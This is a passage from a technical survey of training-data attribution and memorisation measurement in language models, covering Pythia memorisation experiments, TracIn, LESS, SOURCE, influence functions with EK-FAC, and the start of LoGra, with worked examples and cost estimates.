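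*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compares the loss on the same sentence in an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model, and relates the gap to how many copies each training corpus contained. This comparison has a version of the parallel-trends problem, because one model family may have lower loss on a particular author for reasons unrelated to copies, such as the age of the prose. The paper therefore uses only differences between sentences from the same book.

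### What it takes to study a single example

A group's average effect is not a reliable estimate of any one member's effect. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error for one sequence would be about 0.45σ, ten times that for a group of 100. Measuring more sequences would not reduce this error, because the group has only one member. Parallel trends is also an assumption about averages, and a single text can improve much faster or slower than held-out text for reasons other than the model training on it. Choi and colleagues found that most individual texts gained more than the median held-out text when the model trained on them, but the distributions of gains for trained and held-out texts could overlap.

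Comparing against more similar examples can narrow the gap. Ghosh and colleagues approximate a string's counterfactual loss with the loss on held-out strings of similar frequency. They could do this because they generated their strings from a known artificial grammar. For a web page, someone has to decide which other pages count as similar.

Zhang and colleagues obtained estimates for single examples by training 400 models on random subsets of the data, with each document included in about 100 of them. With the same number of epochs, this takes as much compute as 100 training runs on the full dataset. The scores describe an architecture rather than one model. Lesci and colleagues point out that averaging over data orders also hides when the model saw the example, and that earlier researchers mostly measured only the end of training. A memorisation profile describes one model throughout training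 but doesn't give estimates for single examples.

Repeating a training run with a single change is more direct. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each, using eight random seeds and four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a sequence containing a 194-token passage. In the fourth, they left the batch unchanged. Runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step.

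For two of the passages, both fluent prose, they compared the loss on each passage between models that had seen it and models that had seen the other one. After 50 steps, having seen a passage lowered the loss on it by about 0.04 per token, for every seed. At the end of training, they detected no effect. For one passage, the experiment could detect an effect of 0.025, so most of the original effect had probably gone. For the other, the smallest detectable effect was 0.079, larger than the original effect, so the null result is little evidence that the effect had shrunk.

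Speck and Shepard's 32 runs took about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly less than the sampled panel for Pythia-12B, but covered a few short passages in a model roughly a hundredth of the size. Their result also matters for interpreting the Pythia estimates, because the delay between training and measurement varies. The effect of a sequence in the first batch of a Pythia group has nearly 1,000 steps to fade before the next checkpoint, while the effect of one in the last batch has none. The quantity Lesci and colleagues call instantaneous memorisation therefore averages over different amounts of forgetting and probably understates the effect immediately after training.

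A question about only one stretch of training can be tested without repeating the full run. *Rewriting History* (2025) proposes editing the data between two checkpoints and retraining only over that interval. Retraining Pythia for 1,000 steps would take 0.7% of the compute of a full run, and could be used to check an estimate for one group of examples. The retraining would not match the original exactly, because Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser state.

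### Predicting which sequences a model will memorise

Small and large models can have similar group profiles and still memorise different texts. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They used smaller Pythia models and earlier checkpoints to predict which sequences the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorise.

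Precision is the share of predicted sequences that the finished model memorised. Recall is the share of sequences memorised by the finished model that were correctly predicted. The compute column below is approximate and based on the models' sizes and the number of sequences they were trained on.

| Predictor | Training compute, relative to the finished 12B model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
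| 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410M model | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B model after 105 million sequences | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B model after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a small model can recite a text, the large one almost certainly will too. But the 410-million-parameter model missed 60% of the sequences that the largest model memorised, even though its group profile was a good guide to the largest model's. A developer checking that a private document is safe from memorisation needs high recall, and recall was high only after most of the compute had been used.

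To reduce the compute these tests need, Biderman and colleagues shortened the texts instead of sampling them, using only the first 64 of each sequence's 2,048 tokens and only seven checkpoints. Testing every sequence at all seven then takes about 7% of the compute of training. This gives a score for each example, but exact recitation is a crude measure of the effect of training. Lesci and colleagues note that it treats the counterfactual as zero, meaning it assumes that a model could not recite a text it had not seen. That is reasonable for a long, unusual text but not for a predictable one. The measure is also fragile. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the recitation of 10–20% of the sequences they took from this dataset, probably because of small numerical differences between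 computers.

Eichin and colleagues studied 128 sequences in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The finished model could recite 64 of them, of which 32 had occurred more than five times in the training data ("recited") and 32 at most five times ("recollected"). The other 64 were controls with similar numbers of copies that the model could not recite. At each checkpoint, the researchers inserted the sequences into a batch, simulated one training step, and split the resulting change in each sequence's loss into the parts due to the sequence itself, the other training data and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters.

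In the 1-billion-parameter model, the update from training on a sequence pointed more directly towards a lower loss on that sequence if it was memorised than if it was a control. The average alignment, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for controls. The other training data tended to push the loss on recited sequences back up, so the model needed repeated copies to keep them memorised. It did this much less to recollected sequences, which may be why a few copies were enough. An average over both kinds of sequence would combine these different effects.

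These measurements also helped with prediction. At step 10,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model's training, adding them to a simple classifier that used only the loss raised its accuracy at separating memorised sequences from controls from 84.4% to 90.6%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 88.3%. Half of the test sequences were memorised, so guessing would be right half the time. Memorised sequences are much rarer in real training data, where the same error rate would produce many more false positives for each memorised sequence correctly identified.

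The simulation leaves out the optimiser's average of past gradients, because the released checkpoints do not include it, and estimates the average of squared gradients from 256 other sequences. Each decomposition ran on a single Nvidia H200 GPU, and Eichin and colleagues omitted the 12-billion-parameter model because of the computation required. They consider measuring the whole dataset infeasible, but suggest that approximations needing less computation could use the gradients that training already produces.

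## Comparing gradients at saved checkpoints

A memorisation profile describes how strongly a model memorised its training text, but not which examples led to a particular output. TracIn, developed by Pruthi and colleagues, traces a query to individual examples by following the query's loss through training. Training changes the parameters one step at a time, so an example's influence can be defined as how much it changed that loss at the steps that used it. The idea comes from the fundamental theorem of calculus, where a function's change between two points is the sum of its slopes along the path between them.

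### From loss changes to gradient products

Suppose for now that each training step uses a single example. Let wₜ be the parameters before step *t*, and ℓ(wₜ, *q*) the loss on the query *q* at that point. The ideal influence of an example *z* is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used *z*:

influence of *z* on *q* = sum of [ℓ(wₜ, *q*) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, *q*)] over every step *t* that used *z*

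Each training step uses one example, so the influences of all the examples add up to the sum of the loss reductions over all steps. The loss after one step is the loss before the next, so the intermediate losses cancel and leave the starting loss minus the final loss. If the query's loss falls from 8 to 3 during training, the influences add up to 5. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive influence proponents and those with negative influence opponents.

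Computing the ideal version requires choosing the query before training starts, because someone has to measure its loss before and after every step. It also cannot divide the credit within a batch. A first-order approximation gets around both problems. For a small step, the change in the query's loss is approximately the query's gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters. In plain gradient descent, that change is −ηₜ × ∇ℓ(wₜ, *z*), where ηₜ is the learning rate and ∇ℓ(wₜ, *z*) is the gradient of *z*. Therefore:

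ℓ(wₜ, *q*) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, *q*) ≈ ηₜ × ∇ℓ(wₜ, *q*) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, *z*)

A step on a batch of *b* examples uses the average of their gradients, so the right-hand side becomes a sum of *b* terms, one for each example, each divided by *b*. Pruthi and colleagues compared this approximation with the actual change in loss at each step for 100 test images, using a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, and found a correlation of 0.978.

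The approximation still requires the parameters at every step. TracInCP, the practical version, uses only *k* saved checkpoints w₁ to wₖ:

TracInCP(*z*, *q*) = sum of ηᵢ × ∇ℓ(wᵢ, *z*) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, *q*) over checkpoints *i* = 1 to *k*

Anyone with the checkpoints can score a new query long after training has finished.

### An example with two parameters

The gradients below are invented, for a model with two parameters and two checkpoints.

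| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Gradient of the query | (2, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient of example A | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient of example B | (−1, 2) | (2, 2) |

At checkpoint 1, example A scores 0.1 × (2 × 3 − 1 × 1) = 0.5. At checkpoint 2 it scores 0.05 × (1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 0, for a total of 0.5. Example B scores −0.4 at checkpoint 1 and 0.2 at checkpoint 2, for a total of −0.2. By this estimate, training on A lowered the query's loss and training on B raised it. Using checkpoint 2 alone would rank B above A.

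Some researchers use the name TracIn even when they take gradients only from the final model, as in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025). A poor result for "TracIn" is therefore not always evidence against comparing gradients at checkpoints throughout training.

### One-pass training and Adam

TracInCP assumes that the model trains on each example exactly once between one checkpoint and the next, and that the learning rate is constant in between. This is roughly true of an image classifier that trains for hundreds of epochs and saves a checkpoint at the end of an epoch. But a language model pretrained for one epoch trains on each example only once in the whole run. Pythia has 154 checkpoints, 143 of which are 1,000 steps apart. Applied to those 143, TracInCP would count 143 updates for each example when only one took place, and the scores of all the examples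 would add up to roughly 143 times the actual fall in the query's loss.

Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the score as an estimate of the influence an example would have had if the model had trained on it at every checkpoint. This interpretation justifies scoring text that was never in the training data. However, the score then indicates which text would have helped, while researchers usually use attribution to find the training text that actually helped.

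For one-pass training, a natural alternative is to use only the checkpoint closest to the example's own training step. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) do this in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* for a related quantity: how far an example's update moved the parameters towards their final values. They tested the approximation by retraining the 70-million-parameter Pythia model over three stretches of 1,000 steps and saving the parameters at every step. The correlation between exact and approximate values was 0.62 for the stretch starting at step 1,000, 0.81 at step 10,000 and 0.95 at step 100,000. Parameters change fastest early in training, so a checkpoint up to 1,000 steps old is a less accurate substitute in that period. Repeating the test on a larger model would take a lot of compute and storage.

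The assumption about the learning rate matters less when checkpoints are close together. In a run of 143,000 steps, the rate changes little over most stretches of 1,000 steps, but it can change a lot from one checkpoint to the next if only six are spread over the run.

Adam causes a more serious problem because it divides each parameter's gradient by the recent typical size of that parameter's gradients. Suppose this size is 10 for the first parameter in the example above and 1 for the second. At checkpoint 1, Adam would turn A's gradient of (3, 1) into (0.3, 1). Its product with the query's gradient would then be 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 1 = −0.4 instead of the original formula's 5, so A would change from an apparent proponent to an opponent. Adam also averages each gradient with earlier ones, which spreads an example's effect over many steps.

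Pruthi and colleagues noted that the checkpoint formula must be derived again for other optimisers, but expected it to keep its form. However, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reports that treating AdamW, a common variant of Adam, as plain gradient descent is the largest source of error in how researchers configure these methods. Its correction works backwards through every training step, so it needs far more than a few checkpoints.

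### The cost of TracInCP

For *n* examples of *s* tokens each, a model with *p* parameters and *k* checkpoints:

compute ≈ *k* × 6 × *n* × *s* × *p* operations

storage for all the gradients = *k* × *n* × *p* numbers

In one-pass training, *n* × *s* is the number of training tokens, so comparing gradients at *k* checkpoints takes as much compute as *k* training runs. This is three times the compute of a performance panel with the same checkpoints. Scoring all of Pythia-12B's training data at six checkpoints would take as much compute as six training runs, and storing the gradients at half precision would take 21 exabytes.

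Researchers who already have their queries can multiply each training example's gradient by the query's gradient and then discard the example's gradient. Otherwise, they can store compressed gradients. Random projection to 8,192 numbers per gradient would cut storage from 21 exabytes to about 14 TB, but would not reduce the compute. Pruthi and colleagues reduced the work for some models by using only the last layer's gradients, which ignores any influence through the other layers.

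### Finding mislabelled images

The best-known early test of TracIn used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Pruthi and colleagues relabelled 10% of the training images, giving each one the wrong class that a trained model had scored highest. A network trained on the altered data had a test accuracy of 87.0%, down from 93.4% with the original labels. They then ranked the training images by self-influence, each image's influence on its own loss, using nine checkpoints and only the last layer. A mislabelled image should rank high because it is an outlier, so the model learns its label mostly from the image itself.

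The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions, also restricted to the last layer, and for a third method, representer points. Weighting all checkpoints equally worked about as well as weighting them by the learning rate.

This is good evidence that TracIn can find labelling errors, but it does not test how well the method traces a query. Self-influence mainly measures how large an image's gradients are, because the dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length. Tracing a query also depends on the gradients' directions.

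### LESS and the selection of fine-tuning data

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted TracIn to choose data for instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. Given a few examples of a target task, LESS looks for the training examples most likely to reduce the loss on that task. The pool in the experiments had about 270,000 examples.

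LESS works as follows:

1. It trains the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool and saves a checkpoint after each. This warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, with less than 2% as many parameters for Llama-2-7B.
2. At each checkpoint, it computes the Adam update that each example in the pool would cause and projects it to 8,192 numbers. It does the same for the ordinary gradients of the target examples.
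3. It compares them by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, and sums the results over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate.
4. It keeps the 5% of examples with the highest scores and trains the final model on them.

Cosine similarity corrects a bias towards short responses. A response's gradient is an average over its tokens, and averages over fewer tokens tend to have larger magnitude, so a plain dot product ranked short responses too high. The Adam correction also seems to matter, as *OptiSelect* (2026) describes a consistent advantage for selection that accounts for Adam when Adam also trains the model.

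Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama-2-7B scored 49.3 after training on the selected 5%, 46.0 after training on a random 5%, and 49.6 after training on the whole pool. Across three models and three benchmarks, training a model on data selected using its own gradients beat training on the whole pool in five of the nine comparisons. Without the warm-up, selection using gradients from the original Llama-2-7B gave an average of 46.2, barely better than random selection. With the warm-up, using one checkpoint instead of four gave 47.8.

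LESS did not always select examples that resembled the target on the surface. For a Bengali question about a passage, it returned an English example of answering a question from a passage, while a keyword search returned Bengali examples of unrelated tasks.

Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, and storing them in compressed form required 17.7 GB. Selecting data for a new task then took less than a minute. Scoring the whole pool at four checkpoints takes roughly as much compute as fine-tuning on it for four epochs, so LESS saves compute only if developers reuse the gradients for several tasks or models. Reuse across models looks feasible because data chosen with Llama-2-7B also worked well for a larger Llama model and for Mistral-7B.

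These results show that the scores are useful for choosing data, but not that they measure influence accurately. Xia and colleagues say that their formulation does not support counterfactual reasoning. For instance, two copies of a high-scoring document would get the same score, even though the second adds little.

### SOURCE and what happens after the update

TracIn measures an example's effect at the moment of the update, but not how later training changes that effect. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) attributes this omission to the prohibitive computational resources the calculation would require. Later steps can erase a change almost completely, as in Speck and Shepard's experiments on forgetting, so a method meant to predict the result of removing an example has to account for later training.

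*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE for this purpose. The derivation gives an example a weight of 1 + ε, so that ε = 0 corresponds to the actual training run and ε = −1 removes the example. The derivative of the final parameters with respect to ε is then used to estimate the effect of removal.

If the example moves the parameters by a small amount *d* at some step, the training gradient at the next step changes by about H*d*, where H is the curvature. The optimiser subtracts the learning rate η times that change, which leaves (I − ηH)*d*, where I is the identity matrix. Every later step multiplies the result by another factor of this kind, so an exact calculation would need the parameters at every step.

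SOURCE avoids this by dividing training into a few segments and treating the average gradient, the average curvature and the learning rate as constant within each. Over a segment of *K* steps, the repeated factors combine into a single matrix:

S = (I − ηH)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKH)

S determines how much of an earlier change survives the segment. The contribution of an example with average gradient *g* within a segment, when the training set has *N* examples, is

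r = (1/N) × (I − exp(−ηKH)) × H⁻¹ × *g*

With three segments, removing the example changes the final parameters by an estimated S₃S₂r₁ + S₃r₂ + r₃. Multiplying this estimate by the query's gradient at the final model gives the influence score.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a segment of 100 steps, only exp(−5), or 0.7%, of an earlier change survives the segment in a direction with a curvature of 5. In a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.05, 95% survives. SOURCE also scales new contributions differently from an influence function. An influence function divides the gradient by the curvature, which multiplies it by 0.2 in the steep direction and by 20 in the flat one. SOURCE multiplies it by 0.2 and 0.98, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to move far in the flat direction. With a single segment, SOURCE is approximately an influence function corrected for limited training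 time.

SOURCE estimates the average effect of having an example somewhere in the segment, so it does not require the exact step at which the model saw the example. A version for Adam includes the optimiser's rescaling in the matrices.

### Testing SOURCE by retraining

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments for most tests. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score, using 100 subsets for each task and retraining between 5 and 100 times on each subset. The table gives the scores for a small three-layer network trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. Each subset for this task held half the training data.

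| Method | Checkpoints from one run | Scores combined from ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK (compressed gradients, final model) | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence function (final model) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE, using one training run, was as accurate as influence functions averaged over ten runs. TracIn used six checkpoints but was less accurate than the influence function, so saving more checkpoints is not enough if the formula ignores curvature.

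When Bae and colleagues stopped training after three epochs on data with 30% corrupted labels, influence functions, which assume that training has converged, fell behind TracIn. SOURCE remained the most accurate. SOURCE also did well when a model was trained on one dataset and then another, and its behaviour had to be attributed to the first. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages. The main exception was a CIFAR-10 network, where SOURCE did not rank first when scores were combined from ten runs. It was still better than the alternatives at finding images whose removal would make that network misclassify a test image.

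SOURCE needs gradients and curvature estimates at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much compute as an influence function on the final model. Averaging the parameters within each segment of training beforehand reduces this to three times as much, with some loss of accuracy. For one-pass pretraining, the gradients alone at six checkpoints would take as much compute as six training runs.

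The largest model in these tests was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, fine-tuned on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically during the pretraining of large models, in which case SOURCE would need more segments and more compute. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) addresses a different error, which comes from the approximation of the inverse curvature that SOURCE and influence functions both use.

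### Newer models and uses

Sampling makes it practical to compute checkpoint gradients for pretraining data. Nishida and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences from each interval between Pythia's 154 checkpoints. Computing one gradient per sequence takes about 0.1% of the compute of a training run. They found that literary text moved the parameters towards their final values more effectively early in training, and scientific and technical text did so later. TracIn-style scores for queries from four subject areas did not consistently show the same shift. These scores depended heavily on the subject of the queries, so they cannot be used to rank how useful each text was in general.

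Even with a small dataset, trajectory methods can fail to find the source of a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each one. In the task about invented functions, TracIn and SOURCE both recovered fewer than 35% of the relevant documents, while BM25, a standard keyword search, did much better.

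The researchers trace the problem to the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − *p*, so a token predicted with 99% probability contributes only a hundredth of what it would without that factor. Once the model has learned a fact, the words that state it add little to the gradient, and averaging over the document dilutes them further. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by changing the loss to the negative log-odds, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. A layer-by-layer version of TracIn then found nearly all the relevant documents for the invented functions. A simple gradient comparison that ignored the training path improved just as much, which suggests that missing checkpoints were not the main problem. All the answers were single tokens, and the results may differ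 for longer outputs.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) applied TracIn to reinforcement learning, and *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) did so for language models. In this setting, the model trains on its own attempts at a task, called rollouts, and developers want to know which of them taught it a behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), gradient scores picked out the relevant training steps at more than four times the rate expected by chance. A control that used only the size of the gradients, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The scores identified which steps had trained the model, but not which rollouts within those steps were responsible.

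## Using the final model alone, with compressed gradients

TracIn and SOURCE use checkpoints saved during training, but influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, need only the final model. They treat training as a search for the lowest point of the loss, and use the curvature of the loss around the final parameters to estimate where that point would move if one example counted for slightly more or less. If training always ended at the lowest point, the earlier checkpoints would not matter.

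### Deriving the influence function

Let J(θ) be the average loss over *N* training examples and θ* the parameters that minimise it. Giving an example *z* a little extra weight ε moves the minimum to θ(ε), the parameters that minimise J(θ) + ε × ℓ(θ, *z*). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε × ∇ℓ(θ(ε), *z*) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(θ*, *z*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*, *z*)

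where H is the curvature of J at θ*. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the effect on the query's loss. With the sign reversed, so that a positive score means the example helped, the influence score is

score(*z*, *q*) = ∇ℓ(θ*, *q*) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*, *z*)

Adding a second copy of *z* corresponds to ε = 1/*N* and lowers the query's loss by about score/*N*. Removing *z* corresponds to ε = −1/*N* and raises the loss by the same amount.

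Dividing by the curvature can turn a score of zero into a negative one. At the second checkpoint of the earlier two-parameter example, the query's gradient was (1, 1), example A's was (1, −1) and example B's was (2, 2). Plain gradient products give 0 for A and 4 for B. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. Then A scores 1/4 − 1/0.5 = −1.75 and B scores 2/4 + 2/0.5 = 4.5. Because the loss is flatter along the second parameter, a gradient of the same size moves the minimum farther in that direction, so A's disagreement with the query there outweighs their agreement on the first parameter.

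The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the change in weight is small. A strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction at every point, guarantees the single minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has such a loss, and influence functions agree well with leave-one-out retraining for this model. A neural network has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The loss can then curve downwards in some directions. It can also be flat in some directions, in which case H has no inverse.

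Practical versions replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is computed as if the model's outputs were a linear function of its parameters. For the usual language-modelling loss, G has no negative curvature in any direction. Practical versions also add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, which makes the matrix invertible. Damping limits how far the parameters can move in flat directions, so with λ = 0.5, A's score in the example shrinks from −1.75 to −0.78 and B's from 4.5 to 2.44.

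### What the damped formula estimates

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original influence function performs poorly in practice. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced its disagreement with leave-one-out retraining to five sources:

- Retraining starts from random parameters and may settle in a different minimum, while the influence function estimates a change from the current one.
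- Damping holds the parameters close to their current values, and retraining does not.
- If the original model had not converged, retraining to convergence also changes it simply by training it for longer.
- The formula extends a slope in a straight line, while the true response may bend.
- Software can only approximate the multiplication by the inverse curvature.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in every kind of model tested, from small classifiers to language models. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions can be calculated fairly accurately, but that they measure a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

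That question concerns the proximal Bregman response function, the set of parameters that minimises

average over training examples of D(new outputs, current outputs) + ε × ℓ(θ, *z*) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the model's actual final parameters, converged or not. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from their current values:

D(*y*, *y*ˢ) = L(*y*) − L(*y*ˢ) − ∇L(*y*ˢ) · (*y* − *y*ˢ)

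Here L is the loss as a function of the outputs. If L is half the squared error, D is half the squared distance between the new and current outputs, whatever the correct answer is. The objective therefore penalises any change to the model's predictions, even one that improves them. With ε = 0, the current parameters are already the minimum, even if the developers stopped training early. A nonzero ε raises or lowers the weight on *z*, while the other two terms keep the predictions and parameters near their current values. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence for this objective.

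Bae and colleagues argue that this quantity still serves many of the purposes people use influence functions for, such as finding mislabelled examples. For a model that had not converged, they consider it arguably more useful than retraining, because retraining adds the effect of extra training, which is only a nuisance. But because the quantity is local, Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They did not test how well the proximal Bregman response captures the training phenomena that interest them. The formula also has no term for when the model saw an example, so two texts with the same gradient at the final model get the same score, even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last.

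### How EK-FAC makes the curvature manageable

For Pythia-12B, the full curvature matrix would occupy hundreds of exabytes. An older method, LiSSA, avoids storing the matrix and approximates H⁻¹ times the query's gradient through repeated small corrections. Each correction takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results often need thousands of corrections, and the process has to be repeated for every new query.

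Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead. It builds on K-FAC, which makes two simplifications. K-FAC ignores any curvature shared between layers, leaving one block per layer. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the error signals, the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The block then splits into two small tables, A for how the inputs vary together and S for how the error signals do:

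G for one layer ≈ A ⊗ S

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the other. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so the software only has to invert the two small tables.

One of Pythia-12B's 5,120-by-5,120 weight matrices has 26 million parameters. Its exact curvature block would have 6.9 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up 1.4 petabytes at half precision, while A and S together have 52 million entries.

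The independence assumption can make estimates of the curvature's strength inaccurate. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors (those of A ⊗ S) but re-estimates the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. It computes these gradients with tokens sampled from the model's predictions, as the Gauss-Newton matrix requires. The new estimates add one number per parameter, so a square layer needs about three numbers per parameter in total. Damping adds λ to each estimate.

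Grosse and colleagues compared influence estimates with the proximal Bregman response for small networks and for a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC matched the response about as closely as LiSSA did and was orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Both did better than plain gradient products. This confirms that EK-FAC computes the intended quantity, but for this test they did not retrain any model without an example.

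### Searching part of the training data

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They fit EK-FAC once per model, but each query then needs the gradient of every candidate training sequence. Computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as a training run. Saving the gradients would not have helped, because loading a full gradient from disk takes longer than recomputing it.

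One way around this is to pick candidates by shared words. The researchers used a keyword score to choose 10,000 sequences for a query and computed gradients only for those. Choosing by keywords can miss texts like the scene with Hal.

Their other approach was to answer many queries in one pass, which requires holding all the query gradients, already multiplied by the inverse curvature, in memory together. To save space, the researchers approximated each query's gradient matrix by one of rank 32, stored as the product of a matrix with 32 columns and another with 32 rows. For a 5,120-by-20,480 layer, this takes 1/128 of the space. The influence scores hardly changed, and hundreds of queries could share a pass.

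For most of their experiments, they searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or 5.1 billion tokens. This was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. The same number of tokens would be 1.7% of the text that Pythia processed. One pass over these sequences with the 52-billion-parameter model takes up to 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, about 7% of the compute used to train Pythia-12B. Each new batch of queries requires another full pass.

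How much a partial search misses depends on how influence is distributed. Among the sequences searched with the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores followed a power law, so very influential sequences are rare but not extremely rare. Grosse and colleagues accept that the unsearched text probably contained sequences more influential than any they found. But no sequence in the scan scored above 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. A score of 1 would mean that adding a copy of the sequence multiplied the probability of the whole response by about 2.7. They infer that the responses they studied came from many training sequences together.

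The scan also gave evidence against two shortcuts. The first is using only the last layer, which would miss much of the influence, because influence was spread roughly evenly across layers on average and the middle layers accounted for the more abstract connections. The second is a keyword search that ignores word order. A training sequence had a sizeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. Influence fell to nearly zero when the order was reversed, but such a search would rank both versions equally.

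The researchers computed influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters, so these results leave out the attention layers. Many of the queries also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the gradients came from smaller pretrained models.

### Influence on reasoning in two Cohere models

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to find out whether they solve simple mathematical problems by retrieving answers from training text. Their sample contained 5 million documents of 512 tokens, or about 2.5 billion tokens, spread across the models' pretraining batches. It was half the size of the set that Grosse and colleagues searched, and equivalent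 to under 1% of Pythia's training text.

Ruis and colleagues fitted the curvature once for each model, using 100,000 documents. This required estimating more than 300 billion numbers, but computing the document gradients was still the bottleneck. They could make only one pass over the sample, and memory limited them to about 80 queries, so they used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. Testing more questions would require computing the 5 million document gradients again.

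The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. The answer to a reasoning question almost never appeared there, even when it was in the sample. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers, and the top documents often contained a formula or code for the procedure, so the models seem to have learned the method from many texts.

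Factual answers depended more on a few specific documents than reasoning answers did, so a random sample could more easily miss their main sources. The comparison between facts and reasoning is therefore more reliable than any list of a fact's top sources.

Ruis and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, removed the documents with the highest scores and trained again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity, which supports the ranking for fine-tuning data. The main analysis required a further assumption, because the query gradients came from fine-tuned models and the document gradients from the base models, and the researchers had no curvature estimate for the fine-tuning stage.

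### Storing each gradient once

To avoid a new pass for every batch of queries, an organisation can compute each training gradient once, compress it and keep it. Random projection with a matrix P of *k* rows and *n* columns shortens a gradient *g* from *n* numbers to *k*. The influence score becomes

score(*z*, *q*) ≈ (P*g*_q) · (PHPᵀ)⁻¹(P*g*_z)

The curvature matrix now has only *k* rows and columns. TRAK uses this kind of projection, among other steps.

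For large models, the projection itself takes a lot of memory and computation. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) calculates that P would take up 128 TB for a model with 8 billion parameters if the gradient were projected to about 4,000 numbers. Multiplying by P would also take longer than computing the gradient. For a 512-token sequence, the gradient takes about 6 × 512 = 3,072 operations per parameter, while projecting it to 4,096 numbers takes 8,192.

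### Two-sided projection

Choe and colleagues avoid both costs with LoGra, which uses the split of a linear layer's gradient into inputs and error signals. For a sequence of *T* tokens, the gradient with respect to the layer's weights is

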